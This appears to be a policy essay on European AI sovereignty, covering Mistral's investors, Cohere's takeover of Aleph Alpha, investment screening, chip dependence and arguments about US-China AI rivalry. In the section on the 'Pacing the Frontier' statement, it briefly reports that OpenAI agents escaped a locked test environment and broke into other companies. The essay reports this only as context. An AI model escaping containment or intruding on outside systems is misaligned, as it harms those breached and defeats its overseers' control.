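- Local infrastructure: the models run, and the data stay, on machines inside the country.
- Control over use: the user can inspect and change the model, and nobody outside can switch it off.
- Freedom to switch supplier: the user can replace the developer, the cloud company or the chip maker without starting again.

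A French ministry that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers in Lyon has local infrastructure and a good deal of control over how it uses the model, even though the model isn't French-owned. Another ministry might use a model from a French state company but be unable to switch to a different one.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) traces the confusion about sovereignty to the concept's history. States have used the word to mean control over what crosses their borders, effective authority at home, the exclusion of outsiders from that authority, and recognition by other states. AI policies draw on all four meanings. For example, South Korea's push for its own language models is partly a response to GPT-4 describing the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed, which contradicts the Korean government's position and which storing data in Seoul would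 not have prevented.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and write it as a formula:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

D, C, M and N are a country's capacities in data, compute, models and norms (local languages and values), each between 0 and 1. The weights w add up to 1 and reflect how much the government values each capacity. Each capacity grows with spending, but more slowly as it approaches 1. Control over models gets an extra term, θ·D·C, where θ measures how much data and compute reinforce each other. If θ is 0.5 and D and C are both 0.8, the extra term is 0.32. If C drops to 0.2, the term falls to 0.08, so a country with excellent data but few chips gains little extra control over models.

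The government also chooses how open to be to foreign models, clouds and research, on a scale O from 0 to 1. The benefits of openness, g·ln(1 + kO), taper off as O increases, while the risk of dependence, pO, rises steadily. If α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty and λ is its sensitivity to risk, marginal benefit equals marginal cost at O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k, limited to values from 0 to 1. For most plausible values, the best choice lies between isolation and complete openness.

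The model is helpful for thinking about budgets. It can't settle an argument between someone who cares about ownership and someone who cares about data, because the choice of weights already determines the answer. Shareholders matter in it only as far as they affect M. Singh and Sengupta also point out that an AI model under local control when a ministry installs it can become dependent again through updates and outside services, which matters for Mistral's customers.

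### Sovereignty as something to buy

Yew and colleagues worry that companies now selling "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models get to decide what "sovereign" means. They compare this to the Middle Eastern oil concessions of the twentieth century, which gave American and British companies exclusive rights over land and power that challenged the host state's. They admit the comparison is imperfect, since the oil companies came to buy a resource and the AI companies say they are bringing one. But a supplier that promises independence can still extract something from the host, such as data. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology the buyer receives.

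Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* cites a McKinsey projection that sovereign AI needs will account for nearly $600 billion of an AI services market worth over $1 trillion a year. Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, sells cloud services to customers with such needs.

Mistral's own definition of sovereignty supports the critics. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* defines it as control in four areas: data that stays inside the organisation, models the customer can adapt, private and predictable compute, and systems the customer can audit. A bank in Texas could be sovereign by this definition, and an American supplier could provide the service. The definition covers control over use and part of the freedom to switch, but not national ownership or national law, although the appeal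 to European governments rests largely on those two.

The critique has less force against open weights, which the seller can't take back, than against a "sovereign" cloud that an American company runs.

### Who owns Mistral

Arthur Mensch, now chief executive, founded Mistral in 2023 with Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample. The last column below shows the new equity in each round divided by the valuation. The numbers are rough because those for the first three rounds are based on press reports.

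| Round | Raised | Led by | Share of the company sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed (United States) | Over 40% |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz (United States) | About 20% |
| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | General Catalyst (United States) | About 8% |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) | About 15% |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung (South Korea), with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity | About 14% |

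Each funding round dilutes the earlier shareholders. If nobody has sold, the founders and staff should now own around 30% of Mistral and outside investors around 70%. If Americans had bought every share in the first three rounds, those shares would now make up about 43% of the company, but European investors such as the French state bank Bpifrance also bought some. So American investors probably own a large minority, though their purchases in later rounds could conceivably give them a majority.

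Microsoft invested only €15 million, in February 2024, alongside a deal to offer Mistral's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Politicians in Brussels complained, but Britain's competition authority decided in May that the partnership didn't give Microsoft enough influence to count as a merger.

ASML, which makes the machines that chip makers use to print circuits, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral for 11%, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). In the 2026 round, Mistral's funding shifted further away from Californian investors. The EU itself puts money into the Scaleup Europe Fund, according to CzechCrunch's *ChatGPT z Paříže se přejmenoval a do kasy přiteklo 72 miliard*. The state of Luxembourg also invested. Still, at least nine of the 23 investors Mistral named are American, including PSG Equity, BlackRock's funds, Nvidia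 and the three venture firms that led the early rounds.

Voting power in Mistral is harder to establish than share ownership. The company is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a type of French company whose shareholders can write most of their own rules on voting and management, and it hasn't published a breakdown of voting power like the one in Anthropic's prospectus. ASML got one seat on Mistral's strategic committee, in an advisory role. Anjney Midha, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, has also sat on its board. Venture investors normally negotiate vetoes over matters such as a sale or a new class of shares, so Mistral's backers can probably block some decisions but not dictate others.

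### Mistral's machines and its government customers

Mistral borrowed $830 million in 2026 to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for its first French data centre, according to Tech.eu's *AI* (2026). CzechCrunch describes it as a 40-megawatt site near Paris, with less than a tenth of the capacity of the campus Nscale is building for Anthropic in West Virginia. Mistral is building a second site in Borlänge, Sweden, and wants a gigawatt of European capacity by 2030. In Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*, Mensch says Mistral's long-term plan is to rely entirely on capacity it builds itself.

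Two decisions Mistral made in the summer of 2026 complicate its image as a purely European alternative. In July it signed a deal with Microsoft, worth billions, under which its data centres will also serve Azure customers. It also began hosting other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the US Entity List. According to CzechCrunch, the reasoning is that who trained a model is secondary if what matters is control over where it runs.

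Mensch seems to believe this only partly. He told Mint that customers want to be sure of having better models in a year, and that Mistral can guarantee this only by continuing to train its own. That is a good argument, since Beijing could stop Zhipu from publishing the next GLM, and it is also a reason to care who develops a model.

The French state has helped Mistral as a customer. CzechCrunch reports that President Macron told government offices to use Mistral instead of American tools. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the military, and public bodies such as the atomic energy commission, access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. France and Germany also planned a joint project to bring Mistral and the German software company SAP into public administration, with a binding agreement due by mid-2026. The German digital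 ministry, BMDS, said a board chaired by ministers would steer the project.

These contracts give France some influence that its shareholding through Bpifrance doesn't. A large customer can insist on French hosting and on keeping a copy of the weights. But Mistral expects annual recurring revenue above $1 billion this year and counts HSBC and Airbus among its customers, so the French state is one of many customers with influence over the company.

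### Aleph Alpha, sold by mostly German owners

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was Germany's rival to OpenAI. Investors in its funding round of more than $500 million in late 2023 included Schwarz, Bosch, SAP and one American technology company, HPE. In September 2024 it gave up competing on large language models, and by October 2025 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, had lost his job as chief executive, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*.

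In April 2026 Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses and governments, agreed to combine with Aleph Alpha. The companies called it a merger, but Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere* (2026) reports that Cohere's shareholders would get around 90% of the shares. Cohere (2026) announced a definitive agreement on 16 September, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. Two Aleph Alpha executives are to become Cohere's chief operating officer and chief research officer. In mid-November BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026) still described the deal as being in its final stages.

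German money stayed in the company. Schwarz led Cohere's next funding round, which had a target of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars and valued Cohere at about 35.7 billion, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The Canadian government and Nvidia also invested. In ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse*, Forrester analyst Thomas Hutton says he expects Cohere to supply the engineering and commercial leadership and the Germans to supply the capital and political backing, so real power will probably be shared.

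The German government then arranged to keep some control by taking a stake for one euro. The digital ministry confirmed on 26 November that it would take the stake and receive extensive special rights, as finanzen.at reported in *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* (2026). Cohere has committed to securing jobs, research and investment in Germany. These terms fit Reich's argument, since they concern where the work happens much more than who owns the company. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether Berlin could veto a later sale to an American buyer, a power that would make its stake comparable to Washington's golden share in U.S. Steel.

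The German government may take a larger stake in Cohere. According to *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere*, the 2027 budget contains a secret €4 billion item for state shareholdings, and parliamentary sources told *Der Spiegel* that some of it could go to Cohere. Canada put in about €1 billion. Germany and Canada had declared a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February.

Germany is now pursuing sovereignty through a company that is mostly not German. This makes no sense if sovereignty is defined by ownership, but it might under the other definitions, since Cohere will run its models on Schwarz's own cloud and customers can keep the whole system in an isolated network.

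### Ineffable Intelligence, new and American-backed

Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in equity in the first half of 2026, more than any other European AI developer, including Mistral, according to Tech.eu's ranking. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, founded the company in London to build systems that learn from their own experience rather than from human data. In February the Financial Times reported that Sequoia Capital, a Californian venture firm, would lead the round. The companies haven't published how much each investor paid, so the conclusion that most of the money was American is inferred from who led the round.

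Ineffable is an awkward comparison for Mistral because it makes no great claim to sovereignty and has no product that a ministry could depend on. For now, Britain gets a laboratory in London that might otherwise have been in California, and staff who gain experience there. If Ineffable succeeds, most of the profit will probably leave the country.

Other companies may follow the same path. Lightspeed, which was Mistral's first lead investor, and Index Ventures are leading funding talks with Emulate, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026).

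### Whether American shareholders defeat the claim

Critics of Mistral's pitch argue that American investors own much of the company and can steer it. They say these investors will eventually need to sell, most likely to American technology companies, and that in the meantime American law reaches Mistral through them. They conclude that choosing Mistral does not free a customer from Washington's influence.

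The claim that American investors steer Mistral looks weak on present evidence. They probably don't hold a majority of the shares, nobody has shown that they act together, and the newest large investors are Dutch, Korean and European. The Americans may well hold vetoes, and a veto over the next funding round would be useful in a company that keeps needing money, but it would not let them force Mistral to stop working with the French army.

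American investment exposes a European company to American law less than critics suppose. The CLOUD Act covers data that a company holds or controls, and a Californian fund that owns 8% of Mistral has none of Mistral's customer data to hand over. Mistral's own American business exposes it more, because a company with an office and customers in the United States can receive orders there regardless of who owns it. The Azure deal also exposes it, since the Act would cover any data that Microsoft controls in Mistral's buildings.

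The US government already forbids Americans to fund some Chinese developers, and it could in theory do the same to a European one. A ban would reduce Mistral's funding but would not let Washington direct the company, and it would have hurt far more in 2023 than it would now. Majority American ownership would substantially change the legal position, because Washington could order the parent company to make Mistral comply. The critics' case therefore depends mostly on whether an American company buys Mistral.

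### Whether a sale is likely, and who could stop it

Venture funds usually have to return their investors' money within about ten years, which puts Lightspeed's deadline around 2033. Funds can sell their shares when a company such as Google or Microsoft buys the startup, after a stock market listing, or to another investor in a later funding round. Mensch said in January 2025 that Mistral was not for sale and planned to list its shares. Founders sometimes change their minds about selling, and The Information reported later that year that Apple executives had discussed buying the company.

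Aleph Alpha's owners were mostly German, but it was sold to a foreign buyer after it had fallen behind and had no obvious way to catch up. One case can't prove much, but it suggests that a developer's commercial position predicts a sale better than its shareholders' nationality does. If so, American money may have made a takeover of Mistral less likely by keeping it competitive when European funds weren't making investments of that size.

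European governments have considerable powers to refuse a buyer:

| Authority | What triggers a review | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France | A foreign investor takes control of a company in a sensitive field, including AI research. For investors from outside the EU and its close partners, 25% of the votes is enough, or 10% if the company is listed | The economy minister can refuse or set conditions. A deal without approval is void |
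| Germany | An investor from outside the EU and its close partners takes 25% of the votes, or 20% for certain AI products, such as those suited to cyberattacks or surveillance | The economy ministry can prohibit the deal or set conditions |
| European Union | National governments notify the European Commission of deals they are screening | The Commission can give an opinion. It can block a merger only under other laws, mainly on competition grounds |

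In 2020 France refused to let the American company Teledyne acquire Photonis, which makes night-vision equipment for the military. Because the French armed forces use Mistral's models, a minister could easily justify refusing an American takeover of Mistral and would face considerable criticism for approving one.

In December 2025 the EU's Council and Parliament agreed on a revision that would require every member state to screen foreign investment in certain fields, including AI, though national governments would still make the final decision. *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada* (Stan, 2026) describes another approach, in which Europe's cloud act (unrelated to the American CLOUD Act) defines sovereignty by EU ownership and control. Nobody has tested that definition yet. Cohere would probably fail it. Whether Mistral would pass would depend on whether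 officials count shares, votes or the ability to block decisions.

These screening powers apply to sales of companies. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up, including two of its founders, and paid to license its models without buying the company. If an American company did this to Mistral, a minister could perhaps object to the licence but couldn't order Mensch to stay in Paris. Screening also doesn't raise money, so a failing developer will still be failing after a government blocks its only serious buyer.

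### Chips matter more than shareholders

Even if Bpifrance bought out all of Mistral's American investors, the company's servers near Paris would still contain Nvidia chips, and the US government could still require a licence for the next shipment. Chips already delivered would keep working, as would the models customers have downloaded. But Mistral wants to expand from 40 megawatts to a gigawatt by 2030, about 25 times as much, so nearly all the chips it needs have yet to arrive. A slow refusal of licences would do more damage than anything its shareholders could do.

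Chips are therefore a problem for European sovereignty in general but a poor argument against American capital, because a developer wholly owned by the French state would have the same supplier and probably fewer chips.

Europe has bargaining power because ASML, Mistral's Dutch shareholder, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC needs for Nvidia's best chips. But ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego, so the United States could also stop the supply of machines.

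## Whether cross-border ties undo the picture of two national teams

Mistral has ties to several other countries, as do most AI companies. The table below covers six of these companies. A dash means the company has published too little to fill the cell.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI | Mistral | ByteDance | Manus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | Delaware | Britain, under an American parent | United States | France | Cayman Islands | Singapore |
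| Headquarters | San Francisco | London | Palo Alto | Paris | Beijing | Singapore |
| Votes | Seven founders, plus a trust that picks most directors | Alphabet | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | — | Zhang Yiming | — |
| Foreign capital | Small Gulf and Singaporean stakes | Through Alphabet's listed shares | Small Gulf stakes in SpaceX | Large American minority, plus Dutch and Korean money | About 60% with global institutions | Chinese investors, including Tencent |
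| Research sites | United States, London, Zurich | London, California, Zurich | — | — | China, Singapore, United States | Singapore; also China, by one account |
| Compute | Mostly from American companies | Google's own | Colossus in the United States, a Saudi site planned | France, with Sweden planned | China, and rented chips in Malaysia | Runs on other companies' models |
| Customers | Just over a third of revenue from abroad | About half of Alphabet's revenue from abroad | — | European governments and companies, among others | Douyin in China, TikTok elsewhere | Abroad, with Chinese products planned |
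| Who can compel it | United States | United States; Britain over its London staff | United States | France; United States through chips | China; United States over its American business | China, despite the Singapore base |

xAI comes closest to having one country in every row, and even xAI has Gulf investors and a Saudi data centre on the way. The table also shows how little foreign capital has to do with votes, most clearly at ByteDance.

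### The entanglement argument

People who doubt the two-teams picture often point to ties like these. Their case, which could be called the entanglement argument, goes roughly like this:

1. The members of a national team belong to one side.
2. They share that side's aims.
3. Someone can coordinate them.
4. The leading AI companies meet none of these conditions.
5. So they aren't national teams, and governments that treat them as teams will make bad policy.

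A company can belong to a national team without belonging to it exclusively. A football club in London can have an American owner, a Spanish manager and players from a dozen countries, and it still has opponents and a home ground. Google DeepMind's London headquarters makes it partly British, but not neutral between the United States and China.

The condition about shared aims is harder for the companies to meet. Anthropic wants democracies to lead in AI, yet it refused the Pentagon's terms. One refusal doesn't show that Anthropic is neutral, since members of a real team also quarrel with its management. A neutral company would be as willing to help Beijing as Washington, and Anthropic plainly isn't.

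The entanglement argument is strongest on coordination. American developers compete for the same customers, researchers and chips. OpenAI is cutting off Cursor because a competitor bought Cursor, and SpaceX can take back the computing power it rents to Anthropic. Competition law also prohibits American developers from acting as a team in some respects. Beijing has more ways to coordinate its companies, but Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot still compete hard with each other.

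### "Pacing the Frontier"

The best evidence of aims shared across companies is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that staff of rival AI companies published on 28 July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. They believe that companies are close to automating AI research, that the resulting systems could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country can realistically slow down alone.

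The timing probably helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI also endorsed the aim of the statement and offered to work on the tools with other laboratories, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

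In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the day it appeared. The list had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, together 98% of the list. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026).

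Staff of rival companies had acted together before. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging limits on military AI. They accused the government of playing the companies off against each other, a tactic they thought would fail once staff at each company knew the other's position, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The signers worked for competing American companies and were resisting a demand from their own government.

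It is much less clear that these aims cross national borders. The list of signatories to "Pacing the Frontier" gives employers but not places of work, so nobody can count how many worked outside the United States. At least four worked for companies with headquarters abroad. Three were at Inherent, which SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) describes as based in London, and one anonymous signatory was at Mistral. Many more may have signed from Google DeepMind's London offices, but even if all 191 Google signatories worked there, they and the other four would make up only 17% of the list. OpenAI and Anthropic each had only about 200 staff in Britain early in the year, so signatories outside the United States were probably a small minority. There is no sign of anyone from a Chinese company among the signatories.

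The signatories also disagreed about China in their comments. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought coordination between American laboratories was feasible and saw an arms race with China as the larger threat. His colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advanced. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped coordination would become possible once people in each country saw that people in the other also wanted to slow down. Willison noted that Amodei had warned, days before the statement came out, about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones.

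So the statement is better evidence against the idea of a race than against the idea of two national teams. More than a thousand people on what most observers would call the American side asked the American government for a way to stop racing.

### Who commands in a crisis

Defenders of the two-teams picture can accept everything in the table and still argue that only the last row matters. In June 2026 the US government got Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide with a single letter, and Anthropic's Gulf shareholders, British staff and foreign customers had no say. The Chinese government got Meta's purchase of Manus undone, although Meta is American and Manus was in Singapore.

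History also supports the picture of two national teams. British and German businesses had close ties before 1914, but these did not prevent the war. During the war, the judges in the Daimler case looked past a company's English registration to the Germans who controlled it.

Companies also struggle to change sides by adding new ties. The fashion company Shein moved its management to Singapore and stored its data locally, but still failed to list its shares in New York or London. Milhaupt and colleagues conclude that its Chinese suppliers outweighed the legal restructuring.

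This reply explains which side a company would end up on in a crisis better than it explains whether the company acts as a member of that team beforehand. Most of what determines the outcome of an AI race happens in ordinary years, when executives decide for themselves what to train, whom to hire and which customers to serve. A state that takes control of a laboratory in a crisis may also find that the laboratory no longer produces much.

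### Ties as weapons

A more ambitious reply is that ties between countries can increase the power of states. The political scientists Farrell and Newman developed this theory in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), against an older liberal view that Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye did much to establish. Keohane and Nye thought global networks made countries depend on each other, which makes coercion less effective. Nye later argued that states with entangled computer systems are less likely to launch cyberattacks that would also hurt themselves.

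Farrell and Newman think this gets the shape of networks wrong. They describe a network as nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because a payment system that every bank uses is worth more than one that few use. Over time a handful of hubs therefore handle most of the traffic, and switching away from them becomes expensive because everyone would have to switch together. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, but most of them are in the United States and a few other rich countries, whose governments can use them in two ways:

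- **Watching the network.** A state with legal power over a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one person could observe everyone.
- **Cutting others off.** The state can stop an adversary from using the hub, or punish third parties for dealing with the adversary. They call this the chokepoint effect.

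A state can watch the traffic through a hub or cut others off from it only if the hub falls under its jurisdiction and its own laws and agencies allow it to give the necessary orders. This explains why the United States can use some hubs more fully than others. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange transfers, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could watch without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other countries be cut off.

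Online frontier models fit the theory well. Users around the world send their questions to the servers of a few American companies, and American investigators can demand stored records with a warrant. The June 2026 letter, an attempt to cut off access, suggests that export law could now provide for AI models what Farrell and Newman found missing for the internet, although the letter's legality was doubtful. On this theory, a British hospital's subscription to Claude gives Washington something it can threaten to cut off, without constraining Washington at all.

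Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory goods that have many suppliers and don't need a shared network. A published open-weight model is close to being such a good. For example, nobody controls a hub that all copies of Qwen must pass through.

Using a chokepoint also gives people a reason to build alternatives to it. Chinese companies are already moving money from Nvidia to domestic chips. According to The Cairo Review, the restriction on Fable may have made Chinese open models more attractive abroad, because users don't have to worry that Washington will interrupt their access.

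Finally, the United States is no longer the only country with chokepoints. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell's Programmable Mutter post about a 2025 article he wrote with Newman, quotes the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, as saying that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths. Each government has since suspended some of its controls in return for the other doing the same. This restores part of the older liberal argument, since each side now holds back because the other can retaliate. But the restraint comes from minerals and chips, and there is no evidence that either government held back because of who owns shares in an AI company or works for one.

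### Companies as powers, the race as fiction, and state takeover

Other writers reject the two-teams picture for reasons that have little to do with ownership. Ian Bremmer, who founded the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, treats the largest technology companies as powers in their own right. In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), he complained that most analysis of US-China technological competition was "stuck in a statist paradigm".

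Bremmer's favourite example is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Elon Musk supplied it to Ukraine in 2022 and then refused to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. In his 2025 article *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer says that even the Pentagon couldn't change Musk's mind. By then he had revised the theory. Governments had fought back with export bans and industrial policy, which hurt companies that depended on open markets, such as Apple, and helped those close to Washington, such as Palantir. He now saw a "technopolar" United States, in which a few companies shape public policy, facing a China whose companies serve the Communist Party's goals.

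Bremmer's revised view keeps the two sides but reverses the chain of command on one of them. The evidence since then is mixed. Musk left his government role in May 2025 and soon quarrelled with President Trump, who threatened his companies' contracts. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business but kept its two limits, and the government still wanted its cybersecurity models.

The race may also be partly a harmful fiction. In 2018 the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was seriously racing, because it makes people cut corners on safety and treat cooperation as naive. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* argued that there was little evidence that China was rushing to build superintelligence.

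The view that the AI race is a fiction has some merit. China's "AI Plus" policy aims to spread AI through industry and public services, which is a different goal from building the most powerful model first. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has objected to comparisons between AI chips and atomic bombs, and The Cairo Review takes his objection as a warning that such comparisons can be self-fulfilling, though Huang has a commercial interest in selling more chips to China. The bigger problem for the fiction view is that both governments now act on the race. Chip bans, travel restrictions on researchers and the Manus order all have real effects, whatever the people behind them originally believed, so the race may no longer be an exaggeration even if it began as one.

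People who expect governments to take over the laboratories think the national teams are still forming. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the American government would start its own superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. The Cairo Review predicts a more gradual process, in which officials would first demand information about models and large computing clusters, then a say in who may use the models, and then classified work and priority access. They would seize a company only if these measures failed or a crisis came.

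This prediction reverses the entanglement argument, because cross-border ties could hasten a takeover. The Cairo Review lists a large offshore compute loophole among the shocks that could bring tighter control from Washington. For Beijing, it lists developers relying on offshore clusters, foreign clouds or foreign capital structures in ways the government finds unacceptable. Foreign shareholders couldn't veto a takeover, but they would make it more expensive, since a government that seized Anthropic would face compensation claims from Abu Dhabi and Singapore as well as from American pension funds.

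### Motive, ability and the score

Arguments about entanglement often conflate three possible effects of cross-border ties. The ties might make countries and companies less keen to race, make them less able to race, or only make it harder to see who is ahead.

Shared ownership could in principle weaken the motive to rush, because an investor with money in two rivals loses on one when the other wins. Suppose that by rushing out its next model a developer gains $4 billion and costs a rival $6 billion. If the developer's owners also hold a fraction s of the rival, rushing is worth 4 − 6s billion dollars to them, so they profit as long as s is below two-thirds. Google holds 13.7% of Anthropic, so with these invented numbers it would still gain about $3.2 billion by rushing, and in fact it keeps building Gemini as fast as it can. The effect is weaker still between American and Chinese developers,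 because ByteDance's foreign investors don't decide what it builds.

Cross-border shareholdings don't reduce a government's wish for military advantage either. And much of the motive for the race is commercial. If Washington and Beijing declared the race over, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for the same customers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted Washington's help to build the tools for a slowdown, which makes sense if they didn't expect their employers to manage it alone.

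Cross-border ties mostly increase a country's ability to race. In the model in *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a country's AI capability grows more slowly once it runs short of chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers. Foreign workers, infrastructure and models delay this slowdown. A rival can cause it sooner by attacking those resources, and the paper cites Iran's use of drones against data centres. The model is a diagram of assumptions with no data behind it, but it fits what companies do. ByteDance rents chips in Malaysia because it can't get enough good ones at home, and American developers raise money in the Gulf to build faster.

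Other governments can later use the same ties to slow a country down. ByteDance's machines in Malaysia depend on US licences, and a data centre in Abu Dhabi is much closer to Iranian drones than one in Texas. Ties that speed up both sides in peacetime therefore also make them more vulnerable in a crisis.

Clancy and Naugle also approach the score by separating the total computing power a country's AI effort can use from the share the country controls itself. Suppose Chinese developers use 100 units of compute and rent 30 of them abroad. The sovereign share is then 0.7. The total matters more for next year's models, but the 70 units China controls matter more for a war.

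Models are harder to credit to one country than chips are. When Cursor trains a Chinese base model further and sells the result in San Francisco, it adds something to both countries' capabilities. When a Chinese developer trains on Claude's answers, some of its progress comes from American work. The resulting uncertainty about which country is ahead is at least as likely to make security officials hurry as to calm them, because they usually plan for the worst case.

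### Whether the two sides are equally entangled

American developers have more ties abroad than Chinese developers do, but most of those ties are to countries other than China. They raise money in the Gulf, Singapore and Japan, get their chips from Taiwan and hire from around the world.

The gap is widest in investment. CEPA puts Chinese direct investment in the United States at $1.4 billion, while the United Arab Emirates alone has pledged $1.4 trillion. The comparison is unfair, because pledges may come to nothing and neither figure covers only AI, but the difference is large enough to show that American technology is much more closely tied to the Gulf than to China, its supposed opponent.

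Chinese developers depend less on foreign staff and more on foreign hardware. They also have foreign shareholders and customers, but their dependence on Nvidia's chips matters most.

If cross-border ties restrain the AI race, it should be the ties between the United States and China that do so, and those are getting fewer. ByteDance has given up most of TikTok's American business, Meta no longer owns Manus, and the US government and Anthropic have both restricted dealings with Chinese companies. The remaining ties are lopsided, with chips and the answers of American models flowing to China, while researchers and free models flow to the United States.

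Third countries have ties to both sides and little power over either. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year, which few other countries could afford. Malaysia can host AI hardware and Abu Dhabi can buy shares in AI companies, but neither could easily replace a supplier that cut it off.

If Washington and Beijing cut every remaining tie between their AI companies, Chinese developers would be hurt first, because they need new chips for each larger model. American developers would be hurt more slowly, as fewer students arrived from Beijing and Hangzhou and some of their Chinese researchers went home.
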